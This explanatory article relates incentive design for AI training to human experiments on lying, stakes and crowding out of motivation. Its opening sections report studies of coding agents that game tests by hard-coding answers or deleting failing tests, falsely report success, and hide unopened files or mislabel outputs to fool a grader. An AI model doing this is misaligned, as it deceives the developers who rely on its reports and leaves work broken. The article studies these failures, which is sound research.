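# Reward size, honesty and gaming in incentive design for AI

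## What reward size, honesty and gaming mean

Incentive design is the choice of what to reward, how to measure it and how large the reward should be. Economists and psychologists study it by paying volunteers for effort, correct answers or reports that nobody can check. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice, because they shape much of a model's behavior by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more outputs like those that score well. In both fields, a larger reward may improve the work, but it may also lead to cheating or lying, or have no effect.

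A coding agent is a language model that can read, edit and run the files of a software project with little supervision. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a function that gives the wrong weekday for dates in leap years. A test suite, a set of small programs that call the function and compare its answers with the right ones, scores the fix 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The suite contains three leap-year dates. The agent then writes a short report telling the developer whether the function now works.

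If the reward for passing the tests grows, the agent may search longer, find the faulty leap-year rule and correct it. It may instead hard-code the right weekdays for the three dates in the test suite, so that the tests pass but all other leap-year dates are still wrong. It may fix nothing and report that the function works, or it may behave exactly as before. It can also combine these responses, for example by hard-coding the three dates and telling the developer that it fixed the bug.

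### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty means reporting what one believes or has observed, whether or not it turns out to be correct. Under the definitions in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the hearer to accept that statement. An agent that tried several leap-year dates, found them right and reports that it fixed the function is therefore honest, even if another date later comes out wrong. An agent that saw a test fail and reports that it fixed the function is lying, even if the test was faulty and the function worked.

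The difficulty is finding out what a model believes. Ren and colleagues asked each model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and compared it with what the model said when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. Logs from real work seldom allow this check. In one session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a feature item by item, and the agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because a database column was missing. The agent may have known it had never tried this step, or it may have believed the feature worked. The paper records the cause as impossible to determine.

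Sometimes an agent's written reasoning shows that it did not believe what it reported. Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the AI research group Transluce, describes an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. Zhang found severe overselling of this general kind in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and agents.

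Honest mistakes are common enough to distort any count of lies. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the claims coding agents made while working, and found errors in 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaved and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required. The agents usually named real functions and files but were wrong about what the code did. An agent that has misread the leap-year rule like this will report a fix in good faith.

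Even so, the errors in final reports mostly overstate success. Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sorted false reports that agents had later admitted to, and overstated success was the most common kind. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, compared final reports with the record of what the agents had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the errors came from random confusion, some agents would report failure after succeeding. The pattern is consistent with dishonesty, but also with sincere overoptimism.

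### Gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. The US standards agency NIST describes the problem as models settling on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward" during training. It can happen because a test suite is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists passing unit tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built programming tasks that agents could easily game by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. They observed explicit gaming by two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

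One way to detect gaming is to hide some of the tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. It measured gaming as the drop in pass rate from visible to hidden tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But the drop can also reflect a lack of skill. Weaker models showed larger drops, and code whose parts work separately but not together may be the best they can write.

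Rates of gaming differ widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training on rewards evidently does not lead to a fixed amount of gaming. But these comparisons hold the tasks constant and change the model, so they don't show how a larger reward would affect any one model.

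Gaming is about how an agent does the work and honesty is about what it reports, so an agent can game a task and still be honest. For example, it could hard-code the three dates and tell the developer so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar case. A model answered a request and then wrote a confession, which a separate grader scored only for honesty. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their actual length, which fooled a weak grader, but it admitted in the confession that it had missed the target. Over the training run, the main answers became less accurate while the confessions became more accurate.

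Agents also make false reports when there is no test to game. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user.

### How training turns a reward into behavior

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by scoring the model's attempts at many tasks. For each task, the training program collects several attempts and gives each one a number, called the reward. It then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less probable. If the model makes eight attempts at the weekday function, two might pass,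 one with a corrected leap-year rule and one with three hard-coded dates. Both earn a reward of 1, so the adjustment makes both kinds of code more likely.

When a program can check the result, tests can supply the reward. For tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a tactful letter, developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each new answer a single score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that both methods discard information. A reward model can learn to favor an authoritative tone or neat formatting because human judges tended to approve of them, and a test checks only the final answer, not how the model being trained reached it.

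If training for a higher score moves a policy very far from the starting model, the policy may produce text unlike anything the reward model learned to judge. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the standard form given by Wang and colleagues, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number the developer picks.

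In the weekday example, suppose the agent has failed to fix the bug, and a grader that cannot check the code gives 1 to a false report of success and 0.2 to an honest admission of failure. The starting model writes the false report 5% of the time. If training raised that to 50%, the average reward would rise by 0.36. The penalty for this shift is β times the divergence between the two policies, which is about 0.83. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.08, so the shift improves the training objective. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.83, which exceeds the gain in reward, so a shift this large makes the objective worse.

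### Why a training reward is not a wage

In training, a reward comes after the model's output and is used to update its weights. The model need not know the size of the reward, or even that there is one. A wage, by contrast, influences workers because they know about it beforehand, want it and decide what to do for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The paper also points out that a coding model can learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about reward. Some models may come to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking, but showing this requires separate evidence.

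Habits of this kind can outlast the conditions that rewarded them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models real software problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it in the project's history, its stored data and the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That explanation fits the results well, but the searches clustered on the hardest problems, where a model weighing its options rather than following a habit would also find searching most worthwhile.

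A payment promised in a prompt, such as "You will receive $1,000 if the tests pass", is text the model reads before it acts. It sets a stake, which is the amount that a person, or a model told of a payment, stands to gain or lose by a choice. Unlike a training reward, the promise doesn't change the model's weights, and usually nobody pays. A model might respond strongly to such promises and hardly at all to the size of its training rewards, or the other way round.

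### Three meanings of "more reward"

Even within training, "more reward" can refer to three different changes. To illustrate all three, suppose a report that falsely claims success earns 1 and one that honestly admits failure earns 0.2.

*Reward scale* is the number by which every reward in a task is multiplied. At a scale of ten, the false claim earns 10 and the admission earns 2, so the false claim still earns five times as much.

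The *reward gap* is the difference between what a dishonest or gamed output earns and what an honest one earns. Here it is 0.8, since the false claim earns 1 and the admission earns 0.2. If only the reward for the false claim rises, to 3, the gap grows to 2.8. Increasing a reward can also shrink the gap, which falls to 0.1 if only the reward for the admission rises, to 0.9.

*Optimization pressure* is how far training or search pushes a policy toward high measured reward. If the rewards stay at 1 and 0.2 and 5% of reports are false, drawing twenty reports and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a false report 64% of the time.

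Scale and gap are easy to confuse because multiplying every reward by ten also widens the gap between them, from 0.8 to 8. If every term in the training objective grew tenfold, only the unit would change, as when a shop switches its price tags from euros to cents. Scaling the rewards makes a real difference only if something else stays the same, such as a KL penalty with a fixed β. For a person, something always does. Ten times the money does not make the work ten times as tiring, and it need not raise the lying cost, which is the amount a person would give up to avoid telling a lie.

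Gaming can also earn more on average than honest work when both receive the same reward for success. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, imagine a programming task so hard that a fair attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and an exploit has a 50% chance of fooling them. If a pass is worth 1 either way, the fair attempt earns 0.1 on average and the exploit earns 0.5. An easier task would close that gap without a change to the reward.

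### Two simple answers

One common view of larger rewards is that everyone has a price, so a large enough reward will make anybody lie. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) noted that most accounts of dishonesty imply something like this, but that earlier experiments did not appear to confirm it. Those experiments had used fairly small sums and compared different people. Hilbig and Thielmann instead followed the same people through repeated die rolls at different payoffs, some above €100, and found that payoff size did matter.

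The other answer is that incentives only change effort. On this view, a bigger reward makes the agent search longer for the leap-year rule but doesn't change how truthful its report is. If the bug is too hard for the agent, though, it can also put that effort into finding a way around the tests. The models in Gui's experiment did put effort into the hardest problems.

Both answers assume that the agent knows about the payment and wants it, which is true of a volunteer in a laboratory but may be false of a model in training. Neither specifies which quantity has increased. A more precise test would keep the bug, the tests and the agent the same and increase one thing at a time: a promised stake, the reward scale, the reward gap or the optimization pressure. It would then measure the rates of genuine repairs, gamed passes and dishonest reports separately, since they need not change together.

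## Lying and the size of the stake in human experiments

Researchers have often run this kind of test on people, varying one of the four quantities, the promised stake. They keep the task the same, offer some volunteers more money than others, and measure how much each group lies. Most of the experiments have no audits or fines, so volunteers who cared only about money would lie whenever it paid. Larger stakes often had little effect on lying, but in some experiments they increased it sharply and in others they reduced it.

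### The die-roll task

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the most widely used method for studying lying. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private, with no experimenter in the room, and entered the result on a computer. They earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents at the time, except that a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the experimenters invited students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number showing at the end did not reveal the first roll.

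Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, because anyone can roll a 5. Lying could be detected only in the whole group's reports, where each number should account for about 16.7% if everyone is honest. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% reported a 5, 27.2% reported a 4, and only 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing.

These shares give a rough estimate of how many students were honest. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assumed that everyone who reported one had rolled it. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, which puts the honest share at six times 6.4%, or about 39%. By a similar calculation, at most 22% of students would have reported a 5 whatever they rolled. The surplus of 4s must have come from people who lied but did not claim the best-paid number, perhaps because a 4 looks less suspicious.

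Another 34 students had no die and chose a payment between 0 and 5 francs, and 85% of them took the full 5. Most of the restraint in the main experiment therefore came from having to lie for the money, although a few people seem to hold back even when taking everything is allowed.

To test the effect of the stake, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled every payment for 80 students and paid 79 others in the same sessions at the ordinary rate.

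| Number reported | Ordinary payment (francs) | Share reporting it | Tripled payment (francs) | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.5% | 0 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.2% | 6 | 15.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 15.2% | 9 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 17.7% | 12 | 27.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 39.2% | 15 | 32.5% |

When the stakes were tripled, reports of the best-paid number, 5, fell slightly, from 39.2% to 32.5%. The two sets of reports did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), but the groups were too small to settle whether the stakes affect lying. The drop in 5s is compatible with anything from a true fall of about 20 percentage points to a true rise of about 8. The estimated share of honest people is even less certain. It would rise from 15% to 68% because two students reported a 6 at the ordinary stakes and nine did at the tripled ones.

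Even if people lie just as often, their lies cost more when the stakes are higher. At the ordinary pay rate, the students each took about 1 franc more than honest reports would have earned on average. At triple the pay, they each took about 2.5 francs more.

Experience seemed to matter more than money. Among the 111 students who came back for a second session, the share reporting a 4 or 5 rose from 52% to 77%.

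### Pooling the experiments

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 papers that used the die-roll task or a similar one, such as a private coin flip. The data cover 429 treatments (versions of an experiment) and more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. To compare dice with coins, the paper puts all reports on one scale, where −1 is the worst-paid report, +1 is the best-paid, and 0 is what honest people would earn on average. The average report was 0.234, so people took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying.

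In the experiments Abeler and colleagues analysed, the possible gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Across different studies, each extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 in the average report. Across treatments within the same study, it was associated with a rise of 0.003. The second estimate is better evidence of cause and effect, because treatments within one study tend to share a country, a task and a type of participant.

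Both figures are small, but they are effects per dollar. If the relationship were a straight line, a rise of 0.003 per dollar would add 0.15 over a $50 increase. That is more than half of the average report of 0.234, although people would still be far short of +1. If lying instead rose over the first few dollars and then fell, a straight line fitted to all the results might be nearly flat even though the stake affected lying.

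About half of the people in the pooled data were students. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports a die-roll experiment with a broader online sample from the United Kingdom. Again, the size of the stakes had no noticeable effect on how much people lied.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pools 565 experiments with about 44,000 participants and covers a wider range of tasks. Besides die rolls and coin flips, it includes matrix tasks, in which people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and then report how many they found. It also includes sender–receiver games, in which the sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chooses an option, which decides what both of them earn. If the receiver believes a lie, the sender usually gains at the receiver's expense.

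Economists call the sender–receiver game strategic because the sender's payment depends on someone else's decision. As Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) summarize the results in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, larger payments increased lying in strategic games but not in non-strategic ones such as die rolls. They add that a lie in a sender–receiver game changes how much one person earns compared with another, so the result reflects people's views about fair shares as well as their reluctance to lie.

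*Meaningless Means #3* (2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, objects to such averages. It examines another of Gerlach and colleagues' results, that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and only 30% in coin-flip tasks. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from a single paper whose participants could win a piece of chocolate, and people who don't want chocolate have no reason to lie for it. Counting that paper once instead of 48 times would have raised the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. The die-roll results included 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom appeared to lie for money. Averages like these depend on which prizes and people researchers happened to choose.

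In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and still found a gap of 20 percentage points between the two tasks. But they agreed that the averages partly reflect the mix of incentives and participants, and that controlled experiments are the best way to establish causes. The objection also weakens the contrast between strategic games and die rolls, since researchers may have used different sums and different people in each. It applies much less to experiments that randomly assign people to different stakes in the same game.

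Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out dull ones, in almost all their measures of dishonesty. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analyzed 286 test results from 99 articles and concluded that only a small proportion of the findings would hold up if researchers repeated the experiments. A single surprising result about stakes therefore deserves less confidence than its p-value suggests.

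### Why larger stakes need not produce more lies

Gary Becker's economic model of crime, published in 1968, assumes that people compare the gain from an offense with the likely punishment. The die-roll task has no punishment, so on this model everyone should report a 5. To explain why most people don't, economists add costs that exist only in the liar's mind. A person lies when

gain from lying > intrinsic cost + exposure cost.

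The lying cost consists of an intrinsic cost and an exposure cost. The intrinsic cost is the discomfort of lying even if nobody will ever know, including damage to one's self-image as an honest person. The exposure cost is the discomfort of looking like a liar to somebody else, such as the experimenter.

Suppose 100 people can each gain the same amount by lying. Thirty never lie, 20 always lie, and the other 50 have intrinsic costs of lying spread evenly from 0 to 20 euros. Ignoring the exposure cost for now, if the gain is 2 euros, 5 of those 50 lie, which brings the total to 25 liars. If the gain is 10 euros, 25 of them lie, and the total is 45.

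Suppose there is also an exposure cost equal to 80% of the gain. A gain of 2 euros is then worth only 0.40 euros and tempts 1 of the 50, while a gain of 10 euros is worth 2 euros and tempts 5. The number of liars rises only from 21 to 25. An experiment with 80 people in each group would probably miss a difference that small, and its results would look as if money had no effect.

Larger stakes can reduce lying if the exposure cost grows faster than the gain. Suppose the exposure cost is 1 euro for a gain of 5 euros, 4 euros for a gain of 10 and 16 euros for a gain of 20. A liar's net gain is then 4, 6 and 4 euros, so the number of liars rises from 30 to 35 and then falls back to 30.

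Le Maux and colleagues derive the same possibilities in a more general form. Let *m* be the payment for telling the truth and *n* the payment for lying, and multiply both by a factor *x*. For someone who values every euro equally, the gain from lying is *x*(*n* − *m*). Suppose the exposure cost is a fixed fraction *v* of the money the liar claims, or *vxn*. Raising *x* then makes lying more attractive only if

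*v* < (*n* − *m*)/*n*.

For example, if a report of 6 pays six times as much as a report of 1, the threshold is 5/6 for someone who saw a 1 and could claim a 6, and 1/3 for someone who saw a 4. If *v* is one half, higher stakes make the person who saw a 1 more likely to lie and the person who saw a 4 less likely.

The exposure cost may grow with the stake for two reasons. People may feel more ashamed of looking as if they lied for 50 euros than for 50 cents. A larger stake may also make others more suspicious of a winning report. Suppose 100 people flip coins, 50 get heads, and heads wins a prize. If 10 of the 50 who got tails claim the prize, one in six of all claims is false. If a bigger prize tempts 20 of them, two in seven are false. Anyone who claims heads then faces more doubt, which discourages some people from lying.

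Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to test for both an aversion to lying and an aversion to being seen as a liar. In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported which of two results they got. When only 10% of draws paid the higher amount, claiming that result looked suspicious. When 60% did, the claim was easy to believe, and the share of people who lied to get the higher payment was almost 30 percentage points larger. An aversion to lying alone cannot explain the difference, because the lie was the same in both versions.

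In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check whether each report was true. People exaggerated less than they did when nobody could check. Only two of the explanations Abeler and colleagues compared fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg questions whether people dislike lying for its own sake. He repeated a sender–receiver game in which a lie would earn both players more if the receiver believed it. Many senders still told the truth, but when asked, most of them said they had expected the receiver not to follow their message. If so, telling the truth was the better way to mislead, and their honesty does not show an aversion to lying. He then ran two new experiments to look for a pure aversion to lying and found no evidence of one. His result makes honesty in sender–receiver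 games harder to interpret, but it does not rule out that lying hurts people's self-image in the die-roll task, where no receiver can disbelieve the message.

Averages can also hide opposite responses to the stake. According to Le Maux and colleagues, Hilbig and Thielmann's repeated die rolls suggested that some people ignored the payoff, some lied more as it rose, and others lied less. If the last two groups are about the same size, the overall rate of lying hardly changes, even though the stake affects many individuals.

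### When nobody can discover the lie

If fear of exposure keeps people from lying more as stakes rise, removing it should make them respond more strongly to money. Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this in 2017 with a version of the task called a mind game. A participant thinks of a number, sees the result of a die roll, and reports whether the two match. Participants in an ordinary die-roll task might suspect a hidden camera, but no camera could reveal a lie about a number that exists only in the participant's head. Le Maux and colleagues report that lying increased with the payoff in this experiment once people had no reason to worry about exposure.

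A later mind game, described in Rahwan's doctoral dissertation, *Dishonesty* (2022), showed a much weaker response to the size of the reward. Rahwan and her colleagues randomly assigned 2,015 online workers to maximum rewards of $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50 and asked them to complete ten rounds. Reported wins increased by less than 5% as the reward rose 500-fold, though the increase was statistically significant.

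The design may explain part of the difference. An honest player would guess all ten coin flips correctly only about once in a thousand tries, so someone who claims ten wins looks like a liar even though no single claim can be checked. Lying therefore still carries some risk of exposure. Payment also depended on a lottery, so nobody could be sure of receiving the $50.

Rahwan also asked participants how moral they felt just after the task and again the next day. Just after the task, the average answer did not depend on the size of the reward, which doesn't support the idea that lying hurts people's self-image more when the stake is larger. The 169 people who had cheated the most were the only group to feel significantly less moral a day later, although they had rated themselves as less prone to guilt than others. If people don't foresee this feeling, it can't deter them from lying.

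Hiding who made a report, as distinct from hiding whether it was true, had no clear effect in an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. They gave students an envelope of five coins and told them to keep what they had won. One group dropped the leftover coins into a box, so that nobody could link an envelope to a person, while the other group left their envelopes on their desks. In the first group, 32.9% took the full five francs, compared with 29.3% in the second, a difference well within chance. Perhaps the students had never worried much about the experimenter's opinion, or perhaps they held back to protect their self-image, a motive that anonymity does not remove.

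Le Maux and colleagues used a game in which the experimenters could see every lie. Over 20 rounds, 560 participants in Rennes opened numbered boxes on a computer screen and reported the first number they had seen. The software recorded which box they had opened. The instructions promised no penalties and anonymous decisions. One group could earn 0.10 to 0.60 euros depending on the number reported, a second group ten times as much, and a third group forty times as much, or 4 to 24 euros.

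Multiplying the payments by ten made almost no difference. Among participants who learned nothing about how others behaved, 32.5% lied at the lowest stakes and 31.6% at the middle ones, but only 20% lied at the highest. The same drop appeared among participants who learned how many others in their group had lied. Across both sets, the share of people who never lied rose from 35.6% at the lowest stakes to 48.1% at the highest.

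A dislike of looking dishonest that rises quickly with the stake would produce this pattern, since a participant may hate to look dishonest over 24 euros but not care about 60 cents. However, people who opened a 1 had much more to gain by lying than people who opened a 5, and the difference in euros was forty times as large at the highest stakes as at the lowest. Under the formula, the gap between their rates of lying should therefore have widened with the stake, but it stayed at around 30 percentage points. Le Maux and colleagues conclude that participants paid more attention to the distance between the numbers than to the money.

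They also mention that the drop may have occurred because participants felt grateful for a generous offer or were reluctant to take so much from the researchers. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives from a fear of exposure.

For *The wages of dishonesty*, Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017) paid online workers in India a bonus that depended on the reported results of six coin flips. Lying increased as the reward rose from $0.50 to $3, then declined at higher rewards, a pattern Le Maux and colleagues describe as hump-shaped. The largest rewards exceeded the workers' average daily wage. This pattern is possible if concern about being exposed, or discomfort about taking so much, starts small and then outweighs the gain as the reward grows.

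Comparing only $0.50 with $3 would suggest that larger stakes cause more lying, but comparing $3 with larger stakes would suggest that they cause less. The effect of the stake may also depend on whether the experimenter can see the truth. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) compares observed and unobserved games online and warns that being observed has such a strong effect that it can hide the effects of other changes. If a larger stake doesn't change how much people lie in an observed game, that is therefore only weak evidence that it wouldn't change how much they lie in private.

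### When the lie hurts someone else

The money a liar gains in a die-roll task usually comes from a research budget, but in a sender–receiver game another participant loses when the lie works. Belot and van de Ven (2019) used such a game in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* Each seller drew a card showing whether an imaginary product was good or bad, then met a buyer face to face. The buyer earned €20 for guessing the quality correctly and nothing otherwise. The seller earned more if the buyer guessed that the product was good, whether or not it was.

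At low stakes, the seller received €18 if the buyer guessed "good" and €12 if the buyer guessed "bad", so a successful lie was worth €6. At high stakes, the seller received €30 for a "good" guess and nothing for a "bad" one. Sellers with a bad product lied 38% of the time at low stakes and 71% of the time at high stakes. Each seller played at both levels, and the order made a large difference. Those who began with high stakes lied 87% of the time, then 27% when the stakes fell. Those who began with low stakes lied 48% of the time, then 54% when the stakes rose.

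The first halves give the cleanest comparison, because no seller had yet played at the other stake level, and the gap there was 39 percentage points. Belot and van de Ven attribute part of the order effect to a general decline in lying over time. In a second experiment with online chat instead of meetings, a group that stayed at low stakes throughout also lied less in the second half.

In extra sessions with 28 participants, sellers with a bad product lied 54% of the time when a successful lie was worth only €2. When the gain later rose to €30, they lied 86% of the time. Because lying was already common at €2, a larger stake had limited room to increase it.

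Concern about being exposed as a liar does not easily explain why the stake mattered so much here. Buyers never learned the truth, but the experimenters knew which card each seller had drawn. They also knew the true numbers in Rennes, where high stakes reduced lying. One difference between the two games is what honest participants could earn. In Rennes, the payment for the truth rose along with the payment for a lie, so even the unluckiest honest participant could earn €4 in the high-stakes version. In Belot and van de Ven's game, raising the stakes cut the seller's payment after a "bad" guess from €12 to nothing. Sellers may have lied more to avoid earning nothing, as well as to win the bigger prize.

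*Externalities, stakes, and lying* (Gneezy and Kajackaite, 2020) tested how harm to another person interacts with the size of the stake. Participants could earn money by lying to the experimenter, who could later see whether they had told the truth. In one version, a lie also reduced a second participant's earnings. At the original stakes, people lied less when somebody else would lose money. With stakes five times as large, they lied just as much as when there was no victim. In the model, concern for the victim adds a further cost to lying, which can outweigh a small gain but not a large one.

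Other experiments found little concern for victims even at low stakes. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a version in which another student received whatever remained of the 5 francs, and reports did not change significantly. Abeler and colleagues found nearly a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant, and people behaved much as they did when it came from the researchers. The harm may have to be obvious before it has any effect, and it is less obvious in a die-roll task, where the victim just gets the remainder, than in a sender–receiver game, where the liar addresses the victim directly.

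Concern for a victim may also grow with the sum at stake. Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed 17,303 supposedly lost wallets to staff at institutions in 40 countries and recorded whether anyone contacted the owner. People were more likely to report a wallet that contained more money, even though they had more to gain by keeping it. The owner also had more to lose, and keeping a large sum may feel more like theft than keeping a few coins.

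The wallets are closer to everyday life than dice, but they test something slightly different, because failing to return a wallet does not require a false statement. The recipients also met the person who handed it over, so they may have worried that somebody could trace it to them. More money in the wallet raised the owner's loss, the finder's gain and possibly this worry, so the experiment cannot show which of them made people more honest. It does show that a larger temptation can coincide with more honesty outside the laboratory.

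### How large "high stakes" have been

Most high-stakes experiments have offered modest sums. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the stakes, the highest payment was about $12. Le Maux and colleagues paid at most 24 euros, and payments in the pooled data of Abeler and colleagues go up to $50. An increase from $0.10 to $50 is 500-fold, and such ratios can make the sums sound larger than they are. Recent designs often use small sums too. *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, a registered plan for an online die-roll experiment, compares prizes of $1 and $10.

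A few researchers have offered larger sums. In a separate project, Rahwan offered bank staff up to about $140 for ten coin flips, but that study was designed to test the effect of professional identity and did not compare different sums. Hilbig and Thielmann's largest payoffs were similar. Even these amounts are far below what people might gain from financial fraud or a false insurance claim, so the flat results for die rolls are weak evidence of how people would behave with that much at stake.

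How much the money means to the person also matters. A reward of $3 is trivial for a student in Zurich, but lying peaked at that amount among the Indian workers in Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiment. In *Hitting Rock Bottom*, Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of need directly, using high-stakes measures of cheating with 5,664 Kenyans. They compared people before and during the Covid-19 crisis, when the pandemic had cut monthly earnings by 51%.

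People cheated much more when more money was at stake. The estimated cheating rate was 29% with low stakes in normal times and 86% with high stakes during the crisis. The larger stake does not account for all of this increase of 57 percentage points, because the crisis itself also caused a sharp and lasting rise in cheating, which was greatest among the people it had hit hardest. Drawing people's attention to their own finances strengthened the effect. The same sum can evidently tempt someone who has just lost half their income much more than someone whose income is steady.

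## Effort, performance and the crowding out of intrinsic motives

In the experiments on lying, money competed with people's existing reluctance to lie. Payment can also weaken such a motive. Economists and psychologists have studied this possibility mostly with work rather than honesty, by measuring how long people keep at a task and how well they do it.

An intrinsic motive is a reason for doing something that doesn't depend on an outside reward, such as enjoying a puzzle or feeling a duty to help. Crowding out happens when a payment or penalty weakens an existing motive. Suppose a student enjoys tutoring a neighbor's child and does it for three hours a week without pay. If the parents offer her $1 an hour and she cuts back to two hours, the payment has probably crowded out some of her enjoyment or goodwill. Total effort can also rise despite crowding out. If they offer $15, she may tutor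 for five hours even though she enjoys it less, because the money more than makes up for it.

Choking under pressure is different, because people who choke try harder but perform worse. If the parents promised the student $1,000 for a good exam result, she might prepare for days and then be so nervous that she explained everything badly.

When a payment ends, the loss of the incentive can reduce effort in a way that looks like crowding out. If the student's five hours fall back to three when the $15 stops, she has lost only her extra reason to work. A fall to one hour would suggest that the payment left her less motivated than before, though annoyance at losing money she had come to expect could also explain it.

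### Small payments and larger ones

In *Pay Enough* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini provide the best-known evidence that a small payment can be worse than none. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test, chosen so that success would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels (about $16) for coming. One group was told nothing about further pay. The other three earned 0.1 (less than three US cents), 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

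| Payment per correct answer (shekels) | Average correct answers | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Students who earned 0.1 shekels per answer did worse than those who earned nothing extra, while students who earned the two larger amounts scored best. The evidence that scores rose between 0.1 shekels and 1 shekel (p = 0.0004) is much stronger than the evidence that they fell between no payment and 0.1 shekels (p = 0.09). If the 0.1-shekel payment had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that fall about one time in eleven.

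Much of the fall came from students who hardly tried. Eight students at the lowest rate scored zero, compared with four of the unpaid students and none at the higher rates. Leaving out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers narrows the gap between the unpaid students and those at the lowest rate from 5.3 answers to 2.4, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Israeli high-school students went door to door in pairs to collect money for charity. Thirty unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, thirty pairs on a 1% commission collected 154, and thirty pairs on a 10% commission collected 219. Nine of the pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs and two of those on 10%. Larger payments had improved on the unpaid result in the entrance test, but here the 10% commission did no better than no pay.

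Other people did not expect such a small payment to lower scores. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 students 1 shekel for every correct answer given by a test-taker, and let them decide whether to give the test-taker 0.1 of each shekel as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay. At the average scores, they would have earned 20.8 shekels each, compared with 28.4 if they had paid nothing.

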